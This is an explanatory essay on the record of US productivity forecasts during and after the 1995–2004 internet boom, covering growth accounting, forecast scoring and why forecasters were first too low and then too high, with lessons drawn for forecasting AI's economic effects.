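# What the record of internet-era productivity forecasts teaches AI forecasters

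## What does a productivity forecast claim, and how can it be scored?

A productivity forecast is an estimate of how fast output per hour of work will grow over some period. Governments use these forecasts to project tax revenue, central banks to judge how fast the economy can grow before prices start to rise, and investors to judge what a new technology is worth. Between about 1992 and 2007, American forecasters had to estimate how computers, and then the internet, would affect that growth.

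Few forecasters anticipated the pickup in US productivity growth around 1995. Once the faster growth was clear in the statistics, they raised their forecasts and expected it to last, but it faded in the mid-2000s. N. Kundan Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* traces both misses, first too low and then too high, in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly poll run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The panel's ten-year forecast of productivity growth stayed at 1.5% a year from 1992 through 1998 and had risen to 2.5% by 2004.

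People forecasting the effects of artificial intelligence now cite these years in support of opposite conclusions. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, began her career there in the mid-1990s, when official figures showed little gain from computers. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, recalled that Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, distrusted those figures and that the boom followed, and she argued from this for patience and an open mind about AI. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, emphasized that the boom petered out after a few years of roughly 3% growth. Frey thinks the United States would be fortunate if AI did even that well, mainly because people must check what AI produces. Kishor drew both lessons from the record, since the professionals were slow and the enthusiasts were years ahead of the data.

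### Output per hour and its sources

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The usual US series, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes government, households and nonprofit institutions. According to BLS's Office of Productivity and Technology, statisticians estimate output in those excluded sectors mainly from workers' earnings, a method that tends to show little or no productivity growth. So if computers or AI make a public school more effective, the headline number will hardly change.

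Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Capital here means equipment, buildings, software and research. Capital deepening is the part of labor productivity growth that comes from more or better capital per hour worked.

Suppose a bakery makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours of work. A year later, the same staff work the same hours with 5% more equipment and make 1,030 loaves, so labor productivity has risen 3%. To find how much of this rise came from the equipment, economists multiply the growth of capital by capital's share of income, reasoning that in a competitive market the owner of a machine earns what it adds to output. If 40% of the bakery's income (after paying for flour and power) goes to the owners of the equipment, the extra equipment accounts for 0.4 × 5 = 2 of the 3 percentage points, a contribution called capital deepening. The remaining point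 is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which might come from a better schedule or less waste. If the bakery had needed 7.5% more equipment to make 1,030 loaves, capital deepening would account for all 3 points and TFP would not have changed.

Growth accounting does the same for a whole economy. Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, supplied the model in 1957, and the BLS still builds on it:

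g(Q) − g(H) ≈ g(A) + s_K × [g(K) − g(H)] + s_L × g(C)

Here g is the growth rate of the quantity in parentheses. Q is output, H is hours worked, A is total factor productivity (TFP), K is capital, and C is the composition of the workforce, its mix of education and experience. The weights s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital and labor, which add up to one. Labor productivity growth is approximately TFP growth plus the contributions of capital deepening and a more skilled workforce.

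The identity follows from the fact that output growth equals g(A) + s_K × g(K) + s_L × [g(H) + g(C)]. Because the shares sum to one, subtracting g(H) from both sides removes it from the labor term and turns g(K) into g(K) − g(H), the growth of capital per hour.

BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts labor productivity growth in 2025 at 2.2%. Capital deepening, which BLS calls capital intensity, contributed 0.9 points, workforce composition 0.4 and TFP 0.8, which sum to 2.1 because of rounding. The mix can be very different in other periods. Labor productivity grew 1.1% a year from 1973 to 1981, according to BLS's *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, with 1.0 points from capital and none from TFP.

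This equation has no separate term for the internet or AI. Servers and software enter through capital, while better ways of working enter through TFP. Economists calculate TFP as the residual that measured inputs leave unexplained, so it also includes the effects of economies of scale, changes in management and errors in the data. A forecaster who expects AI to add half a percentage point to TFP growth usually expects labor productivity growth to rise by more than that, because firms will also buy equipment. It is easy to mistake a TFP forecast for a labor productivity forecast when comparing the two.

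### Why half a point a year matters

Forecasters often disagree by half a percentage point, which sounds like a quibble. Over time it is a large sum. Start from $100 of output per hour and let it grow at a steady rate:

| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $116 | $145 |
| 2.0% | $122 | $164 |
| 2.5% | $128 | $185 |

Raising annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.0% makes output per hour 5% higher after ten years and 13% higher after twenty-five, and it doubles in about 35 years instead of 47. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculated the dollar effect of a larger gap, the slowdown after the internet boom. US productivity growth roughly halved after 2005. If it had continued at its 1995 to 2004 pace, GDP at the end of 2019 would have been about $4.2 trillion higher, or roughly a fifth of the economy.

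These sums assume that the faster growth lasts. In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly on AI and the Economy* (Daly 2026), the San Francisco Fed's president distinguished a one-time adjustment in the level of productivity from a technology that keeps delivering improvements year after year. The two can look identical for a long time. Suppose a technology raises output per hour by 5% in total, spread over ten years. Growth runs at about 2.0% instead of 1.5% for those ten years, just as it would if the technology had raised growth permanently, and then returns to 1.5%. After twenty-five years, output per hour is $152, compared with $164 if the extra half point had continued. A forecaster who projects the good decade forward will be wrong by the difference. The SPF panel of 2004 made an error of this kind.

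A half-point difference in productivity growth is also hard to detect as it happens. According to the BLS, labor productivity growth fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, a one-year swing larger than the effect in dispute.

### Four claims in one prediction

Someone who predicts that a technology will transform the economy may mean that it will spread, that firms will spend heavily on it, that output per hour will grow faster, or that people will be better off. Evidence for one of these claims does not settle the others.

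Enthusiasts in the 1990s inferred from the spread of computers that productivity would rise dramatically. A writer in the New York Review of Books reported their figures. In one sample, about 40% of businesses had invested in computers in 1977, and more than 80% had by the time of the essay. The share of American workers likely to use a computer had doubled since mid-1987, to one in two. These figures were sound evidence of computer use, but they did not measure how much more those workers produced in an hour.

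In *We'd Better Watch Out*, published in the New York Times Book Review on July 12, 1987, Solow (1987) reviewed *Manufacturing Matters*, a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman about the decline of American industry. Cohen and Zysman held that programmable automation had revolutionized manufacturing, and added that they did not need to show any break in the trend of productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. He observed that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan, and wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was complaining that Cohen and Zysman had made a large claim and excused themselves from the obvious test of it, though people have since quoted the line as a puzzle about computers.

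A technology can spread widely and still be a small part of the economy. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, Triplett (1999) reviewed the usual explanations of Solow's 1987 remark. The first was that computers were not "everywhere" in an economic sense, because they made up a relatively small share of GDP and of the capital stock. Growth accounting multiplies the growth in computers per hour worked by computers' share of national income. If that share is 1%, even a 20% yearly rise in computers per hour worked adds only 0.2 points to labor productivity growth.

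Heavy spending does not guarantee a payoff either. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026), productivity may have to nearly triple for the large technology companies' AI investment of about $1 trillion to pay off. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh told a conference in November 2026 that AI could hold growth well above its long-run average. He also warned that, after all the investment, expected returns could fall and cause a slowdown (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). In that case, the spending forecasts would have been right even though the growth forecasts were wrong. Growth accounts would still credit the new equipment with capital's share of income, so the shortfall would appear as weak TFP.

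Output per hour is an even less direct measure of whether people are better off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, describing a period of disappointing productivity growth, pointed out that an ordinary smartphone gives its owner more information and services than a well-connected billionaire could get in the 1990s. Much of what a phone does costs the user nothing extra, and GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. Output per hour can also rise without making most people much better off, if most of the gain goes to a few owners. Warsh (2026), in the August speech *In Our Time*, asked whether and when AI would bring a significant, sustained rise in productivity. He asked separately how much of the surplus would go to AI labs, chipmakers and energy producers and how much to businesses and consumers.

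### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast, we need to know what it predicted, over what period, and according to whose figures. The SPF's productivity question meets these requirements fairly well. The Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* define the forecast as average annual productivity growth over the current year and the next nine, and the bank asks the question only in its first-quarter survey. The answers go back to the first quarter of 1992, early enough to cover the whole internet episode.

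A clear forecast can be short, as a recent bet shows. Erik Brynjolfsson bet Robert Gordon, an economist who doubts that new technology will restore fast growth, that US private nonfarm business productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The terms appear in geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a newsletter piece by a friend and co-author of Brynjolfsson's. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the annualized, utilization-adjusted Total Factor Productivity (TFP) growth rate* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, even specifies the column of the San Francisco Fed's spreadsheet that would decide the answer.

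The choice of series can change how accurate a forecast appears. Frey compared a headline growth rate of 1.8% for the last quarter of 2025 with a San Francisco Fed measure, adjusted for how intensively firms used workers and machines, that showed 0.2% over the year. The date of the figures also matters because statisticians revise them. According to Kishor, the first official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.8%, and later revisions raised it to 2.7%. A forecast of 1.5% for that year would have been 0.7 points too high against the first estimate and 1.2 points too low against the revised one.

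Once the target, horizon and series are fixed, a forecast can be scored by its absolute error, which is the distance between forecast and outcome in percentage points, and its direction, which is whether it was high or low. The SPF panel's forecast of 1.5% was 0.6 to 1.2 points too low, because growth over the following decade was between 2.1% and 2.7%, depending on the starting year. Its 2004 forecast of 2.5% was 1.2 points too high, because growth was 1.3%. Both measures are necessary because errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. A forecast 1.2 points too low and another 1.2 points too high have an average error of zero, even though both were badly wrong.

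Ten-year forecasts made in 1996 and 1997 have nine years in common, so seven such forecasts of 1.5%, made in consecutive years, count as far fewer than seven separate tests. The internet era had one boom and one slowdown, and a forecaster could have got either right by luck.

Most of these forecasts can be scored only on how close they came to the actual figure. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and a single number can't be tested this way because it carries no probability. An economist who forecast 1.5% in 1996 may have thought 3% nearly impossible or quite likely, and nobody can now tell which. The Philadelphia Fed collects probabilities from its panel for GDP growth, inflation and unemployment, but only point forecasts for ten-year productivity growth. The spread of the panel's answers is a poor substitute for probabilities because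 it measures how much the economists disagreed, and each of them may have been far more or far less sure than the spread suggests.

Forecasters of the AI period have begun to do better on this point. In the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* on the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people together gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning his bet. That one figure can't show whether they are well calibrated, because he will either win or lose, but it can count toward a test when combined with many other probabilities from the same people.

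### Who made the forecasts

Internet-era forecasters fall into three groups, which left very different material to score. The private economists on the SPF panel and official bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, published numbers on a regular schedule. Their targets and horizons are mostly clear, so their errors are easy to compute.

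Academic economists who studied computers and the internet were more likely to estimate what the technology had contributed so far, or what it might contribute under stated conditions. Scoring these estimates also requires checking whether the conditions held and deciding whether an estimate of the past was meant as a prediction too.

The remaining group consists of market-research firms and internet enthusiasts. The firms mostly forecast users and sales, so a good score is not evidence of skill at forecasting productivity. The enthusiasts made bolder but vaguer claims. Michael Moynihan, a consultant whom the New York Review writer quoted, called the information superhighway the "single greatest driver of growth" for the next two decades. He gave a horizon but no growth rate and no way to rank one driver against another, so we can't compute the forecast's error.

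## What happened to productivity in the internet era?

US labor productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s. It stayed high for about nine years and then returned to its earlier pace before the recession of 2007–09 began. The table gives average annual growth in the nonfarm business sector, in percent, from BLS data.

| Period | Labor productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
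| 1973–95 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2004–19 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Since 2019 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The latest labor productivity figure runs to the third quarter of 2026 and comes from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on November 5, which incorporates the September revision of the national accounts. The latest TFP figure runs to 2025 and comes from the BLS release of March 2026. Most of the remaining figures are averages of BLS's annual and multi-year rates, from tables issued between 2020 and 2026, because BLS does not publish averages for exactly those periods. The TFP figure for 1973–95 comes from Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, and includes farms. Estimates published at different dates can differ slightly. For instance, BLS's *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019* gives growth over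 2007–19 as 1.4% a year, and BLS now puts it at 1.5%.

Labor productivity growth accelerated in the late 1990s, decades after large companies began using computers. It was 1.1% in 1995, according to BLS's *Labor productivity growth*, then reached 3.1% in 1998 and stayed between 2.7% and 4.3% a year through 2004.

The acceleration in productivity growth in the late 1990s was real. Some economists suspected that it only reflected the strong economy, since output per hour often jumps when firms work their staff and machines harder. But Baily and colleagues report that the San Francisco Fed's total factor productivity series, which adjusts for this effect, shows much the same acceleration.

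The boom was short. Productivity growth fell to 2.2% in 2005 and 1.1% in 2006, while the economy was still expanding. Any account of the period has to explain both why the boom came so long after the first computers and why it ended so soon.

### Making computers and using them

Information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment, can raise productivity both in the industries that make it and in those that use it. Growth accounting records the two effects separately.

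Companies that make IT become more productive when they get more computing power out of the same labor, machines and materials. Statisticians adjust for quality, so if a factory ships the same number of computers as last year and each is 20% more powerful, they record about a 20% rise in output. If the factory's inputs haven't changed, all of that increase is TFP growth. If the whole industry does the same and accounts for 2% of the economy, it adds about 0.4 percentage points to national TFP growth.

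Other companies gain by using the equipment. As computers get cheaper, insurers and warehouse operators buy more of them, which counts as capital deepening.

Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh (2008) estimated both effects in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*. Their growth rates are somewhat lower than BLS's for nonfarm business because they cover the whole private economy, a broader sector. The rows below the first show contributions to labor productivity growth in percentage points.

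| | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth (% a year) | 1.49 | 2.70 | 2.50 |
| Using IT (IT capital deepening) | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| Making IT (TFP in IT production) | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| **IT in total** | 0.65 | 1.59 | 0.96 |
| Other capital deepening | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Labor quality | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| TFP in the rest of the economy | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

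Productivity growth was 1.21 percentage points higher in 1995–2000 than in 1973–95. IT accounted for 0.94 points of that increase, or a little over three-quarters. About 0.61 points came from using IT and 0.33 from producing it.

These numbers may understate IT's role, because when a retailer reorganizes its warehouses around new software, the gain appears as TFP in the rest of the economy. That row rose by 0.28 points in the late 1990s, and the accounts don't show how much of the rise came from IT. The numbers may also overstate IT's role, because if companies had not bought computers, they would have spent some of the money on other equipment.

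Why did IT improve so much faster after 1995? Computers had been getting better since the 1950s, so steady progress in electronics can't be the whole answer. Baily and colleagues give much of the credit to competition. In the 1990s the chipmaker AMD began selling processors comparable to those of Intel, the market leader, and Intel responded by bringing out new generations of chips faster. Economists still dispute whether Intel was inventing faster or releasing designs it already had. Makers of memory chips and personal computers were also competing hard, and prices fell. The official price index for IT investment fell about 6% a year during the boom, according to Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*

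No official series separates the internet from the rest of IT. In the capital accounts, a personal computer counts the same whether its owner uses it for spreadsheets or email. Routers and fiber-optic cable fall under communications investment, along with equipment for ordinary telephone service. Web browsers spread in the mid-1990s, just as productivity picked up, but computer prices were also falling unusually fast in those years, so timing doesn't isolate the internet's effect either. These data can therefore be used to score forecasts for IT or for productivity as a whole, but not forecasts of what the internet alone would add to growth.

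### Fast growth after the crash

Internet share prices collapsed in 2000 and the economy went into recession in 2001. Much of the fiber-optic network telecommunications companies had just built sat unused. If investment in IT had been the only cause of the boom, productivity growth should have dropped sharply.

Productivity growth instead got faster. BLS's *Productivity growth in 2004* (2005) reported average growth of 4.3% a year over 2001–04, and the last comparable three-year run was in 1948–51. Later revisions cut the average to about 3.7%, still faster than in the late 1990s. BLS later noted that fast growth persisted through the recession, which convinced many observers that something had changed.

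In Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh's figures, IT's contribution to labor productivity growth fell by 0.63 percentage points between 1995–2000 and 2000–06, but labor productivity growth itself fell by only 0.20. Larger contributions from other kinds of capital, a more skilled workforce and total factor productivity outside IT production made up most of the difference.

One reading is that productivity rose because companies were cutting costs. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) argued in *Explaining a Productive Decade* that firms whose profits had fallen restructured and did the same work with fewer people, and that this was an unlikely source of future growth. According to BLS, hours worked grew 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2000 but only 0.1% a year from 2000 to 2007, which fits their account. Capital growth also slowed, from 4.7% a year to 3.5%, but capital per hour grew faster than before because hours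 had almost stopped growing. Output per hour can therefore rise quickly even when companies are investing less.

Others see the same years as a delayed payoff. Companies bought a great deal of equipment in the late 1990s and needed several years to learn to use it well. On this view, the technology was still producing gains after spending slowed.

The two explanations, cost cutting and delayed gains from technology, are hard to separate with national data, and they overlap. A company under pressure to cut costs may finally use the software it bought in 1999 to run its back office with half the staff. But the distinction mattered a lot for ten-year forecasts made in 2004, because cost cutting has a limit, while a technology whose benefits were only beginning to arrive might have kept growth high for another decade.

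### A few industries or many?

The growth accounts attribute most of the acceleration to IT, but they don't show which industries benefited. In *US Productivity Growth 1995–2000* (2001), the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, argued that a handful of industries, including retail, wholesale and the makers of computers and chips, produced nearly all of the net acceleration. McKinsey attributed the gains largely to competition and better management, with IT as one of several factors.

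A few industries can account for all of a net gain even when most industries speed up. Suppose two of ten industries speed up and together add one point to national growth. Five others speed up a little and add half a point, and the remaining three slow down and subtract half a point. Seven of the ten industries sped up, but the net gain is one point, the same amount the first two added.

BLS (2002) compared growth in output per hour across 170 industries in 1990–95 and 1995–2000. Annual growth was faster in the second period in more than half of them (97), but it rose by at least 5 percentage points in only 19.

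BLS estimates of TFP growth by industry, which Baily and colleagues reproduce, give a similar picture over a longer period (percent a year):

| Industry | 1987–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 7.41 | 10.27 | 2.24 |
| All manufacturing | 0.83 | 2.05 | −0.02 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 1.56 | 2.55 | 0.17 |
| Information | −0.09 | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Services | −0.74 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
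| Finance, insurance, real estate and leasing | −0.43 | −0.22 | 0.18 |
| Construction | −0.29 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

Computer makers had by far the largest increase in annual TFP growth, but it also rose by about a percentage point in both trade and services. Trade is the best-documented case of an industry that gained by using IT. Large chains such as Wal-Mart and Costco used computers to track stock and manage suppliers, expanded across the country and took business from smaller, less productive shops. Oliner and Sichel, cited by Baily and colleagues, found that restructuring retail and wholesale supply chains contributed as much to the early years of the boom as IT production did.

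McKinsey was right that the gains were lopsided, and largely right to emphasize competition, which drove both the chipmakers and the retailers. But competition is hard to treat as an alternative to the IT explanation. Wal-Mart's advantage depended on its information systems, and those systems became so cheap in large part because AMD and Intel were competing.

### Why the boom ended

Productivity growth slowed before the financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have started the slowdown. Fernald (2014) also used industry and state data to rule out explanations based on the housing and finance bubble. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that made IT or used it intensively, which had also benefited most from IT.

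In Fernald's interpretation, the economy returned to normal after an exceptional decade. In a later paper, he, Byrne and Reinsdorf describe how this would work. By the mid-2000s, companies had already reorganized the supply chain from factory to shop to reduce inventory, waste and staff, and used computers to thin out middle management and administration. A company can make these changes only once. Its costs stay lower afterward but don't keep falling at the same rate.

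If this is right, the boom was a large one-time gain spread over nine years. Labor productivity grew an average of 1.5% a year both before the boom (1973–95) and after it (2004–19), which supports this view. On this account, the boom was the unusual period, and the slow growth afterward needs no special explanation.

Baily and colleagues put more weight on manufacturing, which supplied about half of all US TFP growth between 1987 and 2004 and, on average, none since. The main cause was the computer and electronics industry, which moved the mass production of computers and phones abroad after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Some of the slowdown therefore reflects where companies make the equipment rather than slower technological progress. American engineers still design many of these products, but their work falls outside the manufacturing figures.

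Offshoring can't explain everything, though. Moving factories to Asia does not directly affect a supermarket's productivity, yet TFP growth in trade fell from 2.55% a year to 0.17%. American buyers also benefited less from falling prices. The official price index for IT investment has declined only about 1% a year since 2004, compared with 6% in the boom. Byrne and colleagues found that TFP growth after 2004 was slower in about two-thirds of industries, and the result was similar when the comparison stopped at 2007, before the recession. They also found that holding each industry's share of the economy at its 1987 level made almost no difference, so a shift toward services, where productivity tends to grow slowly, explains little of the slowdown.

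A return to normal growth explains a slowdown this broad better than changes in factories alone, though offshoring probably made the drop larger. Some economists have argued that the slowdown is partly an illusion because the statistics miss much of what digital services provide. For this to explain any of the slowdown, the mismeasurement would have to be worse after 2004 than it was during the boom.

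### The European comparison

European companies could buy the same computers and software as American companies, and they bought a great deal of both, but their productivity did not accelerate. *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer, 2008) reports that growth in GDP per hour worked rose in the United States from 1.2% a year in 1973–95 to 2.3% in 1995–2006. Over the same periods, it fell from 2.4% to 1.5% in the fifteen countries that made up the European Union before 2004.

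Europe lagged the United States partly because it had a smaller IT industry, so it gained less from making the equipment, and partly because its companies invested less in IT. But van Ark and his co-authors found much of the difference in services such as retail and wholesale trade, where the gains came from using IT, which was available to firms on both continents.

*Americans Do IT Better*, by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012), helps explain why access was not enough. They found that US multinationals in Europe got more output from their IT than other multinationals there did, especially in the industries behind the American boom. IT became more productive at European establishments taken over by US companies, but not at those taken over by other multinationals. They traced most of the US advantage to how American firms managed people, including how readily they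 promoted and rewarded good workers and dealt with poor ones.

This result is strong evidence that technology alone doesn't explain the boom, because it comes from comparing firms that operate in the same countries, face the same regulations and buy IT in the same markets. It also fits the pattern in US retail, where the gains went to companies that reorganized their work around computers.

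## What did official and professional forecasters expect?

The SPF panel, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the president, each published a long-run forecast of US productivity growth every winter during the boom. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) collected these forecasts from the original documents. The table gives each group's forecasts of average annual growth over the years ahead, in percent.

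| Made early in | SPF median | CBO | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1996 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1997 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1999 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2000 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2001 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2002 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 2003 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 2004 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. CBO and the CEA forecast output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, while SPF panelists forecast productivity growth with no sector specified. Panelists who had the whole business sector in mind would have given slightly higher numbers, since productivity there grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than in the nonfarm sector between 1973 and 1995. The horizons also differ, at about eleven years for CBO, ten for the SPF and six to nine for the CEA.

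Even so, the three groups' forecasts rose and fell together. All were near their lowest in 1997, jumped in 2000, peaked in 2001 and fell after that year's recession.

### Late to the boom

The official forecasts of the mid-1990s fell even further short of actual growth than the SPF panel's forecast of 1.5%. In January 1997 CBO expected 1.2% a year (1.15% before rounding), and growth over the following decade was at least 0.9 points higher. The CEA also forecast 1.2% that winter. Its forecast was nearly two points too low because its shorter horizon fell almost entirely within the boom, when growth averaged 3.1%.

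The SPF's median forecast of productivity growth fell from 1.5% in 1996 to 1.27% in 1997, even though productivity had already begun to accelerate, because the figures published that winter showed it slowing. Alice Rivlin, CBO's first director, and her Brookings colleague Robert Litan wrote in *The Economy and the Internet* (2001) that virtually no one, inside or outside the government, had anticipated the boom.

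When forecasters did change their views, they did so abruptly. Between early 1999 and early 2000 the SPF median went from 1.55% to 2.40%, and the CEA raised its forecast from 1.3% to 2.0%. Part of the increase came from a change in measurement. In late 1999 government statisticians overhauled the national accounts and began counting software as investment, which raised measured growth for earlier years as well. That fall the Philadelphia Fed asked its panel how much the overhaul had changed their estimates of long-run growth, and the average answer was about 0.2 percentage points. Most of the increase had another cause, probably several strong years in a row that the panel could no longer dismiss as luck.

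### Productivity and the projected surplus

By January 2001 CBO was forecasting 2.7%, more than twice its figure of four years earlier. The forecast mattered outside economics because CBO uses it to project the federal budget. Rivlin and Litan explained that the president and Congress need an estimate of how fast the economy can grow before they can know what surplus or deficit to expect.

Productivity growth affects the federal surplus through taxes. Growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour equals growth in total output, and the wages and profits that the government taxes grow with output. Faster productivity growth raises federal spending much less than it raises revenue, so most of the extra revenue adds to the surplus. The government can use a surplus to pay down debt, which reduces its interest bill and makes later surpluses bigger.

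Suppose an economy starts at $10 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy at the time, with hours growing 1% a year and the government collecting 20% of output in taxes. If productivity grows 2.7% a year instead of 1.2%, total output over the next ten years is almost $10 trillion higher and tax revenue about $2 trillion higher, before any saving on interest. Just over half of that $2 trillion arrives in the last three years, the years a forecaster knows least about. In January 2002, CBO cut its productivity forecast from 2.7% to 2.2%, which by the same arithmetic would have lowered ten-year revenue by about $0.7 trillion.

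The large surpluses never came, but not because CBO had overestimated productivity growth. When the budget was back in deficit in 2002, productivity was growing faster than CBO had projected.

The 2001 forecasts of productivity growth were good. CBO's 2.7% a year and the SPF panel's 2.5% were both within about 0.4 points of the outcome. BLS's figures put growth over the decade at about 2.3% a year, assuming that 2007–10 matched the 1.5% average of 2007–19. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because output per hour jumped in 2009 as firms cut workers.

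### Still high as the boom ended

In both 2001 and 2004, the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) panel forecast productivity growth of 2.5%. The 2001 forecast was about right, and the period it covered included four years of the boom. The 2004 forecast covered only one boom year and was at least a percentage point above the 1.3% to 1.5% growth that followed.

The official forecasters did better than the panel in 2004. CBO expected 2.2% and the CEA 2.1%, roughly 0.6 to 0.9 points too high. Their caution helped in 2004 but had made their forecasts less accurate in the 1990s, so it is hard to credit either group with more skill. The official forecasts were lower in most years, which is an advantage when growth is about to fall.

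Rivlin and Litan reported that both CBO and the White House budget office expected growth to slow to about 2% by 2010. They added that optimists thought this too gloomy because the same agencies had missed the boom. The agencies' forecast turned out to be too high.

Productivity growth had already dropped by 2006 and 2007, but most forecasters treated the drop as temporary. In a 2008 retrospective, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh collected the long-run projections that other forecasters had made in those two years. The projections for the nonfarm business sector ranged from 2.0% to 2.6% and averaged about 2.3%. Growth averaged 1.5% over 2007–19, so every projection was too high, the lowest by half a percentage point.

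Those projections fell within a narrow range, but the forecasters were looking at the same ten years of data and making similar assumptions about it, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh also projected productivity growth of 2.4% a year in their base case and 1.4% in their pessimistic case. They saw "little likelihood" of a return to the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s. Actual growth was within about 0.1 percentage points of the pessimistic case. They deserve some credit for working out what a bad decade would look like, but they gave the pessimistic case no probability, and "little likelihood" is too vague to score.

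The table below sets the main forecasts against the growth that followed. All growth rates are in percent a year.

| Forecast | Forecast growth | Growth that followed | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, 1997 | 1.2 | 2.1–2.7 | 0.9–1.5 too low |
| SPF, 1997 | 1.3 | 2.1–2.7 | 0.8–1.4 too low |
| CBO, 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 or more | about 0.4 at most |
| SPF, 2001 | 2.5 | 2.3 or more | about 0.2 |
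| CBO, 2004 | 2.2 | 1.3–1.5 | 0.7–0.9 too high |
| SPF, 2004 | 2.5 | 1.3–1.5 | 1.0–1.2 too high |
| Average of projections, 2006–07 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 too high |

The SPF median fell slowly. It was still 2.0% in 2008 and fell only to 1.9% in early 2009, during a severe recession, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009). It did not reach 1.3% until 2023. Growth has been faster since then, so that forecast may prove too low as well, though most of its ten years are still to come. The median rose again, to 1.5% by 2024 and 1.6% by 2025, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), and to 1.8% this year.

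### How forecasters learn about a new trend

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that the trend is hard to see. According to Edge and colleagues, the typical yearly swing in US productivity growth is about as large as the whole change in trend in the early 1970s or the mid-1990s. One good year is therefore weak evidence of a better trend, and sensible forecasters should revise their estimate of the trend only a little in response.

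Edge and colleagues turned this into a rule. They assumed that each year's growth is the trend plus a random disturbance, and that the trend itself drifts a little every year. Under those assumptions the best estimate of the trend, a version of what engineers call a Kalman filter, follows a simple formula:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (this year's growth − old estimate)

The weight λ rises with how much the trend drifts relative to the size of the disturbances. It would be zero in the long run if the trend never changed, so forecasters should ignore the latest year, and one if there were no disturbances, so they should believe it completely. Edge and colleagues set λ at 0.115, which follows from an earlier estimate by James Stock and Mark Watson. This value implies that a typical disturbance is about eight times as large as a typical yearly change in the trend.

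A forecaster who thinks the trend is 1.5% when growth rises to 3% and stays there, as it roughly did after 1995, raises the estimate by only 0.115 × 1.5, or about 0.17 points, in the first year. The estimate reaches 2.2% after five years and 2.5% after nine. If growth then drops back to 1.5%, the estimate is still 2.1% four years later and 2.0% after five. The SPF panel's estimate was 2.5% in 2004, 2.0% in 2008 and 1.9% in 2009.

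This example uses smooth growth rates, but actual forecasters had to work with published figures that were later revised. Edge and colleagues ran their rule on the figures available each January. The result dipped in 1997, rose from 1998, fell back in 2002 and rose again in 2003 and 2004, and the SPF average changed direction in the same years. The rule used only past productivity data, and the value of λ came from data ending in 1995, before the boom. The panelists used many different methods and presumably followed the news about computers, yet as a group they behaved much as if they were only updating a running average.

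Better data would have made the forecasters less wrong in the late 1990s, but they would still have been late. When Edge and colleagues repeated the exercise with the figures as revised by 2004, the estimate for early 1997 rose from 1.0% to 1.7%, a large difference. But the rule still gave only 1.8% in early 1999, when the economy had been growing at boom rates for three years.

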